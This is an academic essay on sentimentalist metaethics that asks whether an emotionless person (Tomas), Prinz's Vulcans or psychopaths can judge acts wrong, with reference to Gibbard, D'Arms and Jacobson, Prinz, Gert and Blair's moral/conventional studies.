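A norm that *permits* anger at thieves doesn't require anybody to be angry, so Tomas complies with it by doing nothing. This makes it hard to tell whether he accepts the norm or has merely never been in a position to break it. A norm that *requires* guilt would show the difference. If Tomas stole something, he would break this norm however hard he tried to comply.

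People accept norms for situations they will never face. A pacifist can accept that a general must not shell a hospital, although she will never command an army. Gibbard later treated moral judgments as plans, and he allowed that a person today can plan what to do if she is Julius Caesar deciding whether to cross the Rubicon. Perhaps Tomas can similarly plan to feel guilty if he is capable of guilt and has let a cleaner take the blame for his theft.

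The pacifist, however, can already give and withhold orders, if only to her dog, so she has the ability she would need to follow her norm. Tomas lacks the ability he would need to follow his. Suppose he took the drug that gave him emotions, and someone told him the false rumour about the baker. If he felt a surge of anger, then learned that the baker was innocent and stopped being angry because the anger was undeserved, it would be natural to say that he was applying a norm he had accepted all along. If instead he had to learn from scratch when to be angry, his earlier talk of fitting anger would seem more like recitation. Gibbard's theory doesn't predict which would happen, but it does make Tomas's acceptance of the norm depend on something other than whether he has feelings now.

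Tomas can also apply the norms to other people. He can talk Ruth out of being angry with the lodger's brother or tell the lodger that he should be ashamed. For Gibbard, such discussion is much of the point of having norms, because it helps people coordinate what they do and feel. If Tomas changed the feelings of everyone around him by giving reasons, he would be an influential participant in that discussion, even though he could never change his own feelings this way.

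All of this matters only if accepting a norm differs from having a belief. In *Some problems for Gibbard's norm-expressivism*, Sinnott-Armstrong (1993) argued that where Gibbard solves the problems facing his theory, he in effect gives up expressivism. If so, thinking that anger is rational may just be believing something about anger, and Tomas could think it without having any feelings for a norm to govern.

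### What makes an emotion fitting

Tomas also needs a way to find out which emotions fit. In *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), D'Arms and Jacobson try to explain this for values such as the funny, the disgusting, the fearsome and the shameful, which they think moral philosophers have neglected. They tie these "sentimental values" to natural emotions, which are found in every culture and are hard to unlearn. Their provisional list has thirteen: amusement, anger, contempt, disgust, envy, fear, guilt, jealousy, joy, pity, regret, shame and sorrow.

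Yao divides their method into three stages. The first is research into what typically causes a natural emotion and what it motivates people to do. The second is interpretation, which turns these findings into an appraisal, so that anger, for example, appraises something as an offence. The third is ethical argument, which determines what really counts as an offence. Tomas can do the first stage by reading the research. He can also join in the ethical argument, at least if giving reasons is enough.

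Yao thinks the trouble starts with interpretation. The same psychological findings might support different views about whether an angry person appraises the object of their anger as wrongdoing, an obstruction, or someone else's having power over them. She argues that D'Arms and Jacobson can't choose among these without relying on their own ethical views about when anger is reasonable. So Tomas couldn't learn the standard for anger from psychology alone and then apply it, because he would already need some values to interpret the findings.

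Yao traces the problem to the meaning of evaluative concepts. She finds it plausible that nobody can grasp a concept such as SHAMEFUL without taking part in the practices that give it its point and at least partly internalizing the values involved. This excludes a detached observer such as Petra. Whether it excludes Tomas depends on what internalizing a value requires. He gives and accepts reasons, changes his mind, and keeps to his policy of not stealing even when he could get away with it. Yao states her condition in terms of values and practices, not feelings, but a sentimentalist will doubt that a person can internalize the value of honesty without minding when people lie to him.

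Yao also questions whether D'Arms and Jacobson have correctly sorted reasons into the right and wrong kinds. In an example from their book, Ben is ashamed of his parents, who were poor immigrants, and Beth tells him that he shouldn't be, because he can't help who his parents are. D'Arms and Jacobson call this the wrong kind of reason. Yao replies that it may be the right kind, because Beth may think that people who see the world accurately are ashamed only of what they are responsible for. This sort of excuse is common, so if philosophers of emotion disagree about whether it bears on shame, the boundaries of FITTING are unclear even to people who feel emotions, and not only to Tomas.

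D'Arms and Jacobson claim that nobody can state the fittingness conditions of emotions such as fear, pride and amusement in "response-independent" terms, that is, without mentioning human responses. The claim is most convincing for amusement. A stopped clock in a clock shop is harmless and incongruous but not very funny, so harmless incongruity isn't enough to make amusement fitting. If guilt and anger are like amusement, Tomas can't learn a formula and apply it. *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?* (Berker 2025, *Philosophical Studies*), a commentary on D'Arms and Jacobson's book, challenges their claim. If the challenge succeeds for guilt and anger too, someone could tell Tomas what makes them fitting.

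Even if D'Arms and Jacobson are right, someone can use a standard that refers to human responses without having those responses. A piano tuner who is losing her hearing can tune to what listeners find harmonious by asking them. Tomas could consult Ruth, though he would have to allow that her anger might be unfitting. On D'Arms and Jacobson's view, Ruth has no formula for telling whether it fits either. She has to compare cases, look for inconsistencies and ask whether her anger survives reflection, and Tomas can help with all but the last of these.

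*The alchemists* (Na'aman 2024), another commentary on the book, compares its project to alchemy. D'Arms and Jacobson promise to ground certain values and reasons in facts about human sentiments, but they also treat facts about those values and reasons as fundamental. Na'aman doubts that they can do both. If facts about sentiments explain why some things are shameful, then with enough knowledge of psychology Tomas might work out what is shameful without feeling shame himself. If it is a fundamental fact that cowardice merits shame, he could not learn it from psychology and would have to recognize it in whatever way the rest of us do.

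D'Arms and Jacobson ground the fittingness of emotions in human concerns that are deep and wide. A concern is deep if eliminating it would be impossible or require great sacrifice, and wide if many of a person's other commitments and tendencies reflect it. They defend fitting anger by arguing that people have a deep and wide concern with what others do and why. Olson objects that hostility to outsiders may also be deep and wide, which surely doesn't make it fitting. D'Arms and Jacobson anticipate this objection and answer that critical reflection undermines some human tendencies. Olson then asks why it couldn't also undermine the desire to retaliate, and he finds the nature of fittingness still obscure at the end of their book.

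Tomas could contribute to that exchange. He has no desire to retaliate, so he may find it easier than Ruth does to ask whether anyone's anger is ever fitting. But he may also miss what is at stake. According to the book, sentimental values give reasons to normal human beings, and a shameful trait gives a person reasons to be ashamed whether or not he is disposed to feel shame. A shameless boaster has such reasons and ignores them. If Tomas has them too, he is in the odd position of being able to recognize reasons to feel emotions that he can never feel.

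### Fitting guilt without wrongdoing

The argument from parts assumes that someone can have the concept GUILT without already having the concept WRONG. But the obvious way to explain guilt is as the painful feeling of having done wrong. If that explanation is right, Tomas needs WRONG to understand GUILT, so he can't get WRONG by combining GUILT with FITTING.

Gibbard acknowledged that his account would be circular if guilt involved the thought of having done wrong. As Kauppinen explains, he therefore had to treat guilt as a non-moral feeling or a pattern of reactions. D'Arms and Jacobson have a further reason to deny that emotions contain judgments of this sort. Many people are terrified of flying although they know it is safer than driving. If fear contained the judgment that flying is dangerous, these people would be contradicting themselves. Similarly, a woman who gave up her religion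 years ago may still feel guilty about working on Sunday without believing that it is wrong.

But once guilt no longer contains the thought of wrongdoing, it can be fitting even when the act wasn't wrong. D'Arms and Jacobson themselves gave an example in 1994. If you fire your foreign housekeeper because his presence upsets your children, it makes sense to feel guilty, both for firing him and for pandering to the children's bigotry. Kauppinen points out that you might still think firing him was right, all things considered.

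Kauppinen also imagines that Bill Clinton, after the Monica Lewinsky scandal, thought he should feel guilty so that he could apologize sincerely and repair things with his family, while privately believing that the affair was morally harmless. This example is weaker because Clinton's reason is of the wrong kind. Like the demon's threat, it concerns the good that feeling guilty would do, and Gibbard can answer that he didn't mean reasons of that kind. He must then explain which reasons are the right kind without mentioning wrongness.

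In *Rational Sentimentalism*, D'Arms and Jacobson discuss the myth of Agamemnon, who sacrificed his daughter Iphigenia so the Greek fleet could succeed at Troy. They think that even if he did what he morally ought to have done, his guilt is fitting because he betrayed his child. They conclude that guilt appraises an act as either a wrong or a personal betrayal, so an act can merit guilt without being wrong. So two of the philosophers who did most to develop neo-sentimentalism do not accept its formula for WRONG. Their theory covers the shameful and the funny but leaves open what people are thinking when they think an act is wrong.

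Olson thinks a sentimentalist about wrongness can answer this example. A betrayal may always be wrong in one respect, even when it is permissible overall, and guilt may be merited in that same respect. On this view, Agamemnon's act was wrong and merited guilt as the killing of his daughter, but not as the rescue of his fleet's campaign. Wrongness and merited guilt then coincide again, but the account seems to describe Agamemnon's feelings badly. He would presumably feel guilty about the one thing he did, and it is hard to see how he could stop feeling guilty about it under another description.

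So Tomas faces a dilemma. If guilt contains the thought of wrongdoing, he can't build WRONG from it. If it doesn't, he can build the concept of an act that merits guilt and anger, but that may not be the concept WRONG. Ruth couldn't build WRONG from these parts either, so if she has the concept, she must have acquired it some other way. Rossi and Tappolet, like Wiggins, think people come to grasp ADMIRABLE and ADMIRATION together rather than building one from the other. They are writing about values, not about what is forbidden, but a sentimentalist could say the same about WRONG and GUILT. Tomas would then need another way to learn the pair, since he has no guilt to learn from.

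Kauppinen's diagnosis of what the fittingness formula leaves out may help Tomas. Kauppinen thinks moral judgments have a special authority. People who think an act is morally required believe that they can't legitimately ignore the requirement, whatever they want, and that anyone who ignores it is seriously at fault. Tomas can apparently think of the rule against framing innocent people in this way. But if this authority is what turns a judgment about guilt into a judgment about wrongness, the emotion contributes rather little, and the rationalist formula from the start of the discussion looks like a better account of what Ruth and Tomas share.

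### Children who judge before they can think about fittingness

In *Sentimentalism naturalized*, Shaun Nichols argues that neo-sentimentalists escaped the objections to earlier, simpler theories only by making moral judgment far too complex to match how ordinary people actually judge. On their view, a person who thinks that hitting is wrong is thinking about whether an emotion is fitting, which requires the concept of that emotion and some grasp of what it is for an emotion to be fitting.

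Young children seem to judge acts wrong before they know much about guilt. Nichols relies on evidence that children distinguish moral from conventional rules, which they do from an early age, according to Metapsychology's review of his *Sentimental Rules*. A typical four-year-old will say that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking during a story would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Yet Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian found in 1988 that most four-year-olds expected a boy who had stolen sweets to feel good about it, whereas most eight-year-olds expected him to feel bad.

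The study of stolen sweets doesn't quite prove the point, because the children were predicting how the boy *would* feel. A child could think that the thief will be pleased with his sweets and that he shouldn't be. Small children also make some judgments about fittingness. A girl who shouts "It's not funny!" while her brothers are laughing at her is saying that amusement doesn't fit, even though they are amused. But the thought that guilt would be fitting for one person and anger for everyone else is much more complex, and a child who has just said that hitting is wrong shows no sign of being able to think it.

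D'Arms answered that young children lack moral concepts even though they can use some moral language. Nichols discusses this answer in *Sentiment, intention, and disagreement* and still prefers his own account, on which emotions and internally represented rules each contribute to moral judgment. D'Arms's answer also implies that a four-year-old who cries when a friend gets hurt, and insists that the boy who pushed her did a bad thing, isn't making a moral judgment. Yet Tomas, who feels nothing but can discuss at length when guilt is fitting, may well be making one, which is a strange result for a sentimentalist.

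A neo-sentimentalist could soften this by saying that the child possesses the concept by deferring to her parents as experts. But if partial understanding is enough for her, it is hard to see why it shouldn't be enough for Tomas, who is missing a different part.

The child's case also suggests that WRONG and MERITS GUILT AND ANGER are different concepts, even if they apply to the same acts. She may think that hitting is wrong before she can think about what hitting merits. This order fits the more cautious condition in Oliver-Skuse's *Not quite neo-sentimentalism*, that an emotion should rationally compel the matching evaluative belief. A child could meet such a condition for WRONG. When she is angry with the boy who pushed her friend, she has to conclude that he did something bad, but she doesn't need to think about anger.

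If the concepts differ, the argument from parts shows only that Tomas can think that an act merits guilt and anger. He must take a further step to think that it is wrong, and Oliver-Skuse's condition describes a step that starts from an emotion. Tomas might instead start from his belief that the emotion is fitting. Ruth does this when she reads about a fraud, feels little, decides that the victims are right to be furious and concludes that the fraud was wrong. A sentimentalist who wants to exclude Tomas but not Ruth has to say that her conclusion counts as a judgment of wrongness because on other occasions she reaches such conclusions by being angry.

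## A species without emotions

Jesse Prinz has a more direct reason than the neo-sentimentalists for excluding Tomas. According to his constructive sentimentalism, Ruth thinks that theft is wrong only if she is disposed to feel blame towards people who steal, including herself, and this disposition is enough without her considering which emotions are fitting. Tomas has no such disposition, so on this view he doesn't think that theft is wrong, however well he argues about who should feel guilty.

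In "The Emotional Basis of Moral Judgments" (2006), Prinz considered a whole species like Tomas, which he called Vulcans after the aliens in *Star Trek*. Unlike the television Vulcans, who suppress their emotions, Prinz's have none. They have the concept FAILS TO MAXIMIZE UTILITY, which applies to any act that produces less well-being than some alternative would have. If humans turned out to call exactly those acts wrong, the Vulcans might seem to think about wrongness without feeling anything.

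### From a racing pulse to a moral belief

Prinz bases his theory of morality on a theory of emotion. Like William James, he holds that an emotion is a perception of changes in one's own body. When Ruth is angry, she perceives her heart speeding up and her muscles tensing. Yet her anger seems to be about the lodger, not her pulse. As Ramirez explains in *Critical review* (2013), Prinz solves this problem with Fred Dretske's theory that a mental state represents whatever it has the function of detecting. Losses reliably cause the bodily changes that people perceive as sadness, and the function of those changes is to detect losses, so sadness represents loss. This kind of representation doesn't require thought, since a smoke alarm represents smoke in the same way.

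Ramirez objects that people are sad to lose a friend but not a nickel, so sadness must detect the loss of things they value, which seems to require concepts. Prinz explains this detection with a "calibration file", a store of beliefs, images and memories that can trigger the bodily changes but isn't part of the emotion. Calibration files also explain how a few bodily states can produce many emotions. Anger and indignation may be the same bodily state, which counts as indignation when ideas about injustice trigger it. Ramirez replies that the files alone then distinguish one emotion from another, and he sees no independent reason for leaving them out of the emotion.

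This dispute bears on what the Vulcans lack. They could have all the ideas about injustice in Ruth's calibration file, so if those ideas make indignation a moral emotion, the Vulcans lack only the bodily feeling, such as a racing pulse. Prinz could answer that having these ideas isn't enough to condemn anything, because a person can notice unequal shares and broken promises without being against them. But he would then need to show that only a bodily feeling can turn someone against them.

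Prinz argues in *A construção emocional da moral*, the Portuguese translation of *The Emotional Construction of Morals*, that a sentiment of moral disapproval must include dispositions to blame both oneself and others. Someone who disapproves of stealing would feel guilt or shame if she stole something, anger or contempt if a stranger did, and perhaps disappointment if a friend did. Many people are disgusted by eating insect larvae, and plane passengers are irritated by crying babies, but neither reaction is moral disapproval. Passengers would be angry at an adult who made a similar noise, and would feel guilty if they did the same.

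Ruth's sentiment about stealing is her standing belief that stealing is wrong, which she has even when asleep. In the judgment she makes when she hears about the lodger, her anger has the same function as the word "wrong" in a sentence. Someone who calls a soup "icky" expresses a feeling and also attributes a property to the soup.

### Wrong for whom?

Like McDowell, Prinz compares wrongness to colour, but he defines wrongness by the disapproval an act causes rather than the disapproval it merits. He first defines it by the reactions of normal observers under certain conditions, then drops both qualifications. He drops the conditions as unnecessary, because a sentiment exists in the brain even when it is not producing an emotion. He drops "normal" because people tend to count themselves and those like them as normal.

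The revised definition is that an act is wrong if some observer has a sentiment of disapproval towards it. Prinz means that the act is wrong *relative to* that observer. Otherwise almost everything would be wrong, because somebody disapproves of almost anything. When Ruth calls the theft wrong, she attributes to it the power to cause blame in her. If the lodger's brother has no sentiment against such thefts, he can truly say that it was not wrong.

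People get most of their sentiments from the culture they grow up in. Small children are naturally prone to fear, attachment and distress at other people's distress. Adults punish hitting more severely than talking out of turn, and children learn to associate hitting with strong negative emotions. Prinz thinks this explains how children learn to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Children brought up differently can learn to blame people for different acts, and people in different societies do condemn different things. Prinz infers relativism from this variation and his view that wrongness depends on sentiments. His definition allows for a single morality if everyone happened to have the same sentiments.

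### Two ways to judge without feeling

Prinz accepts that people make some moral judgments dispassionately. Suppose Ruth ticks a box on a questionnaire to say that stealing is wrong. She may feel nothing at that moment, but her answer expresses a sentiment that would make her angry if somebody took her bag.

Prinz's other example is an anthropologist who studies headhunters. When she describes their values, she might say that taking an enemy's head is a good thing to do. She feels no approval and may be horrified. She is reporting what the headhunters approve of, much as Hare's atheist reports what a congregation considers sinful, and her report depends on the headhunters having feelings of approval.

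Vulcans on their own planet could not make either kind of judgment, because they have no inactive sentiments and no neighbours with feelings to describe. On Earth, they could make reports like the anthropologist's. Tomas already does more than report, since he can ask whether everyone around him is mistaken about what is wrong.

### Every fact about killing

Prinz also imagined someone who knows every non-emotional fact about killing, including that it reduces happiness and that nobody could consistently want everyone to kill. Prinz thought she could know all this and still not believe that killing is wrong. He thought that a man with a strong sentiment against killing does believe it is wrong, even if the man has never thought about happiness or consistency.

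The book develops the case through Moral Mary, a counterpart to Jackson's colour scientist. She has had no moral education and never feels guilt or indignation. To find out what morality is, she shuts herself in a room with the works of Immanuel Kant, John Stuart Mill and other moral philosophers. She becomes very good at working out whether an act would maximize utility, and whether it would defeat its own purpose if everyone did it. But she can still wonder whether an act that maximizes utility is morally right. When Kant's theory and Mill's conflict, she can't decide which to follow.

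Prinz adapted this argument from Moore, who held that if we can sensibly ask whether something with a given natural property is good, goodness isn't that property. Prinz rejects that inference. People could sensibly ask whether alcohol was a hydroxyl compound before chemists discovered that it was. He thinks that being able to ask whether an act that maximizes utility is right shows only that the *concept* of maximizing utility isn't part of the concept of rightness.

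Prinz then supposes that Mary develops empathy. She starts to feel guilty when she fails to maximize utility and angry when others fail to. He thinks we can now reasonably say she believes that failing to maximize utility is wrong. If she had developed the same feelings about breaking Kant's rules, we would attribute a Kantian morality to her. He concludes that we credit people with moral attitudes if and only if they have certain emotional responses.

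His description of Mary before the change shifts from saying that she can wonder whether maximizing utility is morally right to saying that she may be unable to, because she doesn't understand "right". If she can wonder about it, she has the concept without the feelings. If she can't, the question is open to us but not to her, and we need a separate reason to believe that feelings are what she lacks.

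The example also removes both moral feelings and moral education from Mary's life. Tomas has had a moral education. He has heard people accuse one another, make excuses and change their minds, and he has learned to do the same. So Mary's confusion after a few years of reading Kant and Mill is weak evidence that he must be confused too.

### What the Vulcans' concept refers to

If human sentiments tracked failure to maximize utility, the Vulcans' concept would apply to exactly the acts we call wrong. Prinz argues that nothing connects our moral concepts to this property. He considers two ways a concept could pick something out.

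- Description: a concept can refer to whatever fits a description that people associate with it, as THE INVENTOR OF THE ZIP refers to whoever invented the zip. Most people who think stealing is wrong don't think of wrongness as a failure to maximize utility, and someone can understand utility perfectly well and still wonder whether maximizing it is right.
- Causation: a concept can refer to whatever reliably triggers it, or to what it has the function of detecting. But failure to maximize utility doesn't reliably trigger blame. Many people condemn sex between consenting adult siblings even when it harms nobody, and hardly anyone feels guilty about buying a second coat when the money would have done more good elsewhere.

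Prinz thinks the same is true of any other property that someone could identify without mentioning feelings, because the acts people condemn have nothing in common except that people condemn them. So WRONG refers to the power to cause blame, and the Vulcans' concept refers to something else.

Prinz allows that if moral concepts did refer to the property Kant or Mill proposed, someone without emotions could think about morality. He would still say that this person lacked the "standard" concept, meaning the one most people in a community use and usually learn first. His case against the Vulcans therefore depends on what "wrong" refers to, unless they must think about wrongness in the ordinary way we do, as well as think about the same thing.

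### Another theory of reference

Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that a word like "water" refers to the stuff most of our samples are made of, even if nobody yet knows its chemistry. "Wrong" might similarly refer to whatever most clear cases of wrongdoing have in common. If the feature murder, theft and betrayal share is undermining cooperation, the Vulcans could discover this and think about it as easily as we do.

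Prinz's example of the siblings would then be much less decisive. People once called whales fish, and biologists concluded that whales weren't fish, not that fish have nothing in common. A philosopher could likewise say that people who condemn harmless incest are mistaken. To rule this out, Prinz needs to show that even the clearest wrongs share nothing apart from our reaction to them, which is much harder.

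*Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* proposes that moral properties are "response-enabled". Philosophers usually use that term for a property that people can pick out only because they respond to it in a certain way, although the property doesn't consist in their responses. On this theory, emotions may have drawn our attention to clear cases of wrongness without determining what those cases have in common. The Vulcans, who have no emotions, could then perhaps learn from us which property we had found.

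Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a problem for theories on which moral words refer to whatever property causally governs their use. They imagined Moral Twin Earth, a planet like ours whose people also use "wrong" to guide what they do. But a different property governs their use of the word, so on these theories "wrong" means something else there, and a visitor from Earth who argued with them about whether a lie was wrong would not be disagreeing with them. That seems mistaken, because we would naturally say that they disagreed. Sean Holland extended the objection to theories that compare moral properties with colours, according to Gert's *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* (2006). Prinz's theory makes this comparison, so he also has to explain why people with different sentiments seem to disagree.

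The same intuition supports the Vulcans' claim to be moral judges. Suppose they teach their children to maximize utility, expect explanations from anyone who doesn't, and bar a surgeon from operating for using scarce medicine to prolong one life by a week when it could have saved three lives. One tells Ruth that she must not leave her savings to her cat. Ruth would probably take this as a moral criticism and argue back. Prinz could say that she and the Vulcan merely want different things done, but it is odd to say this just because the Vulcan has no bodily reaction to her plan.

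Prinz describes only one concept that the Vulcans have, and his use of Moore's question shows why they might need another. If a Vulcan can ask whether they should go on maximizing utility, she has a concept of what they should do that is distinct from the concept of maximizing utility. Lacking emotions doesn't obviously prevent her from asking this. A rationalist would say that she can also ask whether there is a reason to keep a promise regardless of what anyone wants, and that this is close to asking whether it is wrong to break the promise.

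A sentimentalist could object that without emotions, these questions would not influence what the Vulcans do. *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* (2018) develops a version of this objection. It assumes motivational internalism and infers that moral thought involves a disposition to act. A disposition needs an underlying basis, as a glass's fragility depends on its microscopic structure, and the paper argues that emotion is this basis in moral thought. But the paper also mentions the common view that different structures can underlie the same disposition, so even if emotion plays this role in humans, something else might play it in Vulcans.

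### Studying human blame

The Vulcans could refer to wrongness more directly if they came to Earth and studied Ruth. They could measure her heart rate, learn about her upbringing, and form the concept CAUSES BLAME IN RUTH. On Prinz's theory, this concept refers to the property Ruth attributes to an act when she calls it wrong. The Vulcans might apply the concept more reliably than she does, since people often don't know how they will react to something until it happens.

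Prinz's general theory of concepts makes it hard to deny that the Vulcans could refer to the same property as Ruth. He thinks our concept of a dog is made of stored perceptions, while Fodor thinks it could be a word-like symbol in the mind. Prinz points out that either kind of concept could refer to dogs in the same way, by having the function of detecting them. So a symbol in a Vulcan's mind could refer to the same property as Ruth's anger if it had the function of detecting what causes blame in her.

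The Vulcan and Ruth would still think about this property in different ways, just as a man can think his upstairs neighbour is charming and an anonymous restaurant critic is cruel without realizing that they are the same woman. Ruth can likewise be sure that an act makes her feel blame and still wonder whether it is wrong. Prinz accepts this and compares it to the way we recognize birds by their wings and feathers, even though a bird could lack both.

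Ruth and the Vulcan also differ in perspective. If Ruth phones a friend from a station and says that the train is here, the friend can think about the same place, but only as the place where Ruth is. Similarly, the Vulcan can think about what is wrong *for Ruth*. But on Prinz's theory nothing is wrong for the Vulcan, because nothing causes him to feel blame, so he can never truly call anything wrong when speaking for himself.

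Even so, the Vulcan might understand what it would be for something to be wrong for him. A man with no siblings understands "my sister", although in his case the words don't refer to anyone. Prinz can reply that the human concept WRONG uses the emotion itself to represent wrongness, not a description like "what causes blame in me", and that the Vulcan has only the description. If so, the Vulcan lacks a way of thinking about something he can already think about. That lack may still be important, because hearing that an act would make Ruth angry gives him no motive to avoid it unless he has some other reason to care, whereas Ruth's own anger motivates her directly.

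### Unemotional verdicts and hypnotic disgust

Externalists may accept everything Prinz says about human emotions and still hold that the Vulcans judge some acts wrong. In *Should Metaethical Naturalists Abandon de dicto Internalism and Cognitivism?* (2015), Prinz discusses the objection that his evidence mainly shows that moral judgments and emotions occur together. Evidence that human moral judgments always involve emotion won't satisfy externalists, who want to know whether a moral judgment *must* involve it. Such evidence is an even weaker guide to what an imaginary species could think.

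Prinz also replies that if we found people who made moral statements without any disposition to feel emotions, we should ask whether they were expressing the same kind of thought as everyone else. He suspects they wouldn't be, and he thinks psychopaths only seem to understand moral words. "Wrong" would then be ambiguous, and sentimentalism would explain its ordinary meaning. This reply is reasonable if he aims to describe how people normally think. But it is also a large concession, because people without that disposition might still be thinking about wrongness in an unusual way.

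To infer that moral judgments consist of emotions, Prinz also needs an emotion to be enough for a moral judgment. Some of his evidence came from an experiment by Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt (2005), who hypnotized volunteers to feel disgust when they read a certain word. The volunteers then judged people in short stories more harshly if the story contained the word, even when nobody in it had done anything wrong. The effect of disgust now looks weak at best. *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* points out that this threatens the view that moral judgments are emotions, but not the view that they require emotions.

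In *Metaethics and emotions research* (2006), Karen Jones questions what Wheatley and Haidt's result would show even if it were reliable. She argues that we can credit the volunteers with moral concepts only if we assume they would withdraw their verdicts on learning that hypnosis fully explained those verdicts. Genuine moral judgments must respond to reasons, she says, and only neo-sentimentalism or a non-sentimentalist theory can explain why.

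Prinz's distinction between emotions and sentiments can explain why the volunteers should withdraw their verdicts. Their disgust came from hypnosis and not from a lasting disposition to blame such behaviour, so it misled them about their own values. The distinction helps less when the sentiment itself is the problem. Suppose Ruth's parents taught her to disapprove of unmarried mothers. She decided years ago that there is nothing wrong with unmarried motherhood, but she still bristles when she meets an unmarried mother and would be ashamed to be one. On Prinz's theory, part of her still believes that it is wrong. He could add that she now disapproves of her own disapproval. That describes her conflict quite well, but it leaves out why she thinks the old sentiment is mistaken. She thinks these women have done nothing to deserve blame, which is a reason a Vulcan could appreciate.

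### The cost of relativism

On Prinz's theory, when Ruth says headhunting is wrong and a headhunter says it isn't, both may be right. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* raises a related problem. We firmly believe that acts would have the same moral status if our sentiments were different. For example, we do not think cruelty would become acceptable if a chemical in the water made everyone indifferent to it.

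Prinz's theory can accommodate part of this. Ruth judges the imagined cruelty by her current sentiments, and it is wrong relative to those. But the theory also implies that the people who drank the water would be right to say there was nothing wrong with the cruelty. Many philosophers consider that sufficient reason to reject the theory.

Prinz accepts relativism and argues that its consequences are less serious than people fear. Many people can share sentiments, particularly if they grew up in the same culture. Those who don't can still argue about the facts, about whether someone's values are consistent, and about which practices make people happier or a society more stable. Prinz regards consistency, happiness and stability as nonmoral values that can give us reasons to change our morality.

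These replies explain how people with different sentiments might persuade one another, but not how either side could have been mistaken before they changed their minds. They also allow Vulcans to contribute to moral reform. If a Vulcan showed the headhunters how many of their children have died in revenge attacks, they might give up headhunting and come to disapprove of it. On Prinz's theory, the Vulcan would have helped to change a morality without having any moral opinions.

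### Gert on the comparison with colour

In a 2009 discussion of Prinz's book, Joshua Gert focused on the comparison between moral properties and colours. He noted that Prinz relies on a particular view of colour, and argued that a somewhat different view would weaken much of Prinz's case. One reason to doubt Prinz's view is that people don't usually treat colours as relative to each observer. If a man can't tell red from green, we say that he can't see the difference between ripe and unripe tomatoes, not that they are the same colour relative to him. If wrongness were like colour in this respect, a Vulcan who felt nothing about cruelty would be missing something, as a colour-blind person does.

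Gert also thought that Prinz paid too much attention to cannibalism and sexual morality, topics on which people's reactions vary widely between societies. Reactions to an unprovoked attack on a neighbour's child probably vary much less, and so may be more like colour vision.

Prinz thinks that moral responses vary far more than perception does, because upbringing shapes them. He is surely right about sex and food. But if people almost everywhere react the same way to some kinds of cruelty, a sentimentalist could treat those reactions as the standard and be a relativist only about the rest. A Vulcan could then be right or wrong about such cruelty without reacting to it himself, much as Smith's blind woman can be right or wrong about strawberries.

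In his 2006 paper, Gert argues that Holland's version of the Moral Twin Earth objection works against theories that define moral value *directly* by our responses, but not against similar accounts of more basic notions, such as HARM and BENEFIT. He suggests that a moral theory could be built on those notions instead, so that wrongness would depend on human responses only indirectly.

If Gert is right, the Vulcans might not need to feel blame, but they would need to understand harm. The responses that matter for HARM may include avoiding injury and wanting others to avoid it. The Vulcans could avoid injury without emotion, and perhaps also want others to avoid it, if wanting doesn't require feeling. A sentimentalist would then have to argue that a being that has never suffered cannot understand what is bad about being hurt.

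## Psychopaths

Vulcans are fictional, but some real people feel very little when others suffer. The British physician James Prichard wrote about "moral insanity" in the 1830s, and in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described psychopaths as lacking a moral sense. Psychopaths can be intelligent and usually know the rules, yet they lie, steal and hurt people without much remorse. When a psychopath says that stealing is wrong, he may mean what Ruth means, or he may only be repeating what other people say.

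Psychopaths became the main real-life test case for sentimentalism because their fear, guilt and response to other people's distress are weak from early in life. Someone who loses her feelings at forty may keep the moral concepts she formed earlier, but a psychopath has had much less chance to form them through feeling.

Psychopaths have weakened emotions, but they do not lack emotion entirely. James Blair, in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, lists a "diminished capacity for remorse" among the features of psychopathy. Psychopathic traits also vary by degree across the population, according to *Moral identity in psychopathy* (2010). Clinicians diagnose psychopathy with a checklist developed by Robert Hare, which covers emotional traits such as shallow feelings and lack of guilt, but also impulsiveness and criminal history, so two people with the same score may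 differ a good deal in what they feel. Psychopaths also get angry, bored and excited. They are therefore more like Hume's cold person than like Tomas, who has no emotions at all.

Psychopaths have some feelings, which limits what they can show about Tomas. If they make ordinary moral judgments, a sentimentalist can say that the little they feel is enough to make them. If they don't, a rationalist can look for some other impairment that explains why.

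### Hitting and pyjamas

To find out whether psychopaths make moral judgments, researchers needed a test that didn't rely on how they behave. They borrowed one from the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who had designed it for children. Turiel's teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, believed that young children think of wrong acts simply as acts that get punished. Turiel suspected that even small children see a difference between hurting someone and breaking a custom. From the 1970s, he and colleagues such as Larry Nucci tested this by telling children short stories. In one story, a girl might push another child off a swing, and in another a boy might come to school in his pyjamas. The interviewer then asks questions like these:

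- Permissibility: was it all right to do that?
- Seriousness: how bad was it?
- Authority: would it be all right if the teacher said that children could do it?

The interviewer may also ask whether the act would be wrong at another school or in another country, and why it is wrong. As with hitting and talking during a story, most four-year-olds think that a teacher can allow wearing pyjamas but not pushing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, children also give different reasons, saying that pushing is wrong because it hurts but citing the rule or what people expect when they explain what is wrong with wearing pyjamas.

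### Blair's two studies

James Blair gave the test to psychopaths in 1995. He had noticed that some animals stop attacking when their opponent submits, and he proposed that people have a similar mechanism, triggered by sad faces and crying. On his account, a child who hits another child and makes them cry feels bad, and so comes to think of hitting as bad in itself. Blair thought this mechanism didn't work properly in psychopaths, so he expected them to judge that hitting, like talking in class, is wrong only because a rule forbids it.

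Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders, all of them charged with murder or manslaughter. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes the psychopaths as patients in psychiatric hospitals. The participants were adults, but the stories they judged were about the playground. The other offenders distinguished moral from conventional rules on permissibility, seriousness and authority, while the psychopaths did not on any of the three. The psychopaths were also much less likely to explain why an act was wrong by mentioning the victim's welfare.

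The psychopaths made the opposite error from the one Blair had predicted. They treated conventional rules as if they were moral, and tended to say that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that they wanted to be released and were trying to show the staff that they had learned society's rules. The other offenders presumably wanted to be released too, but they still distinguished the two kinds of rule. Perhaps the psychopaths couldn't tell which rules they needed to be strict about, but if they were trying to impress the staff, their answers may not reflect what they thought.

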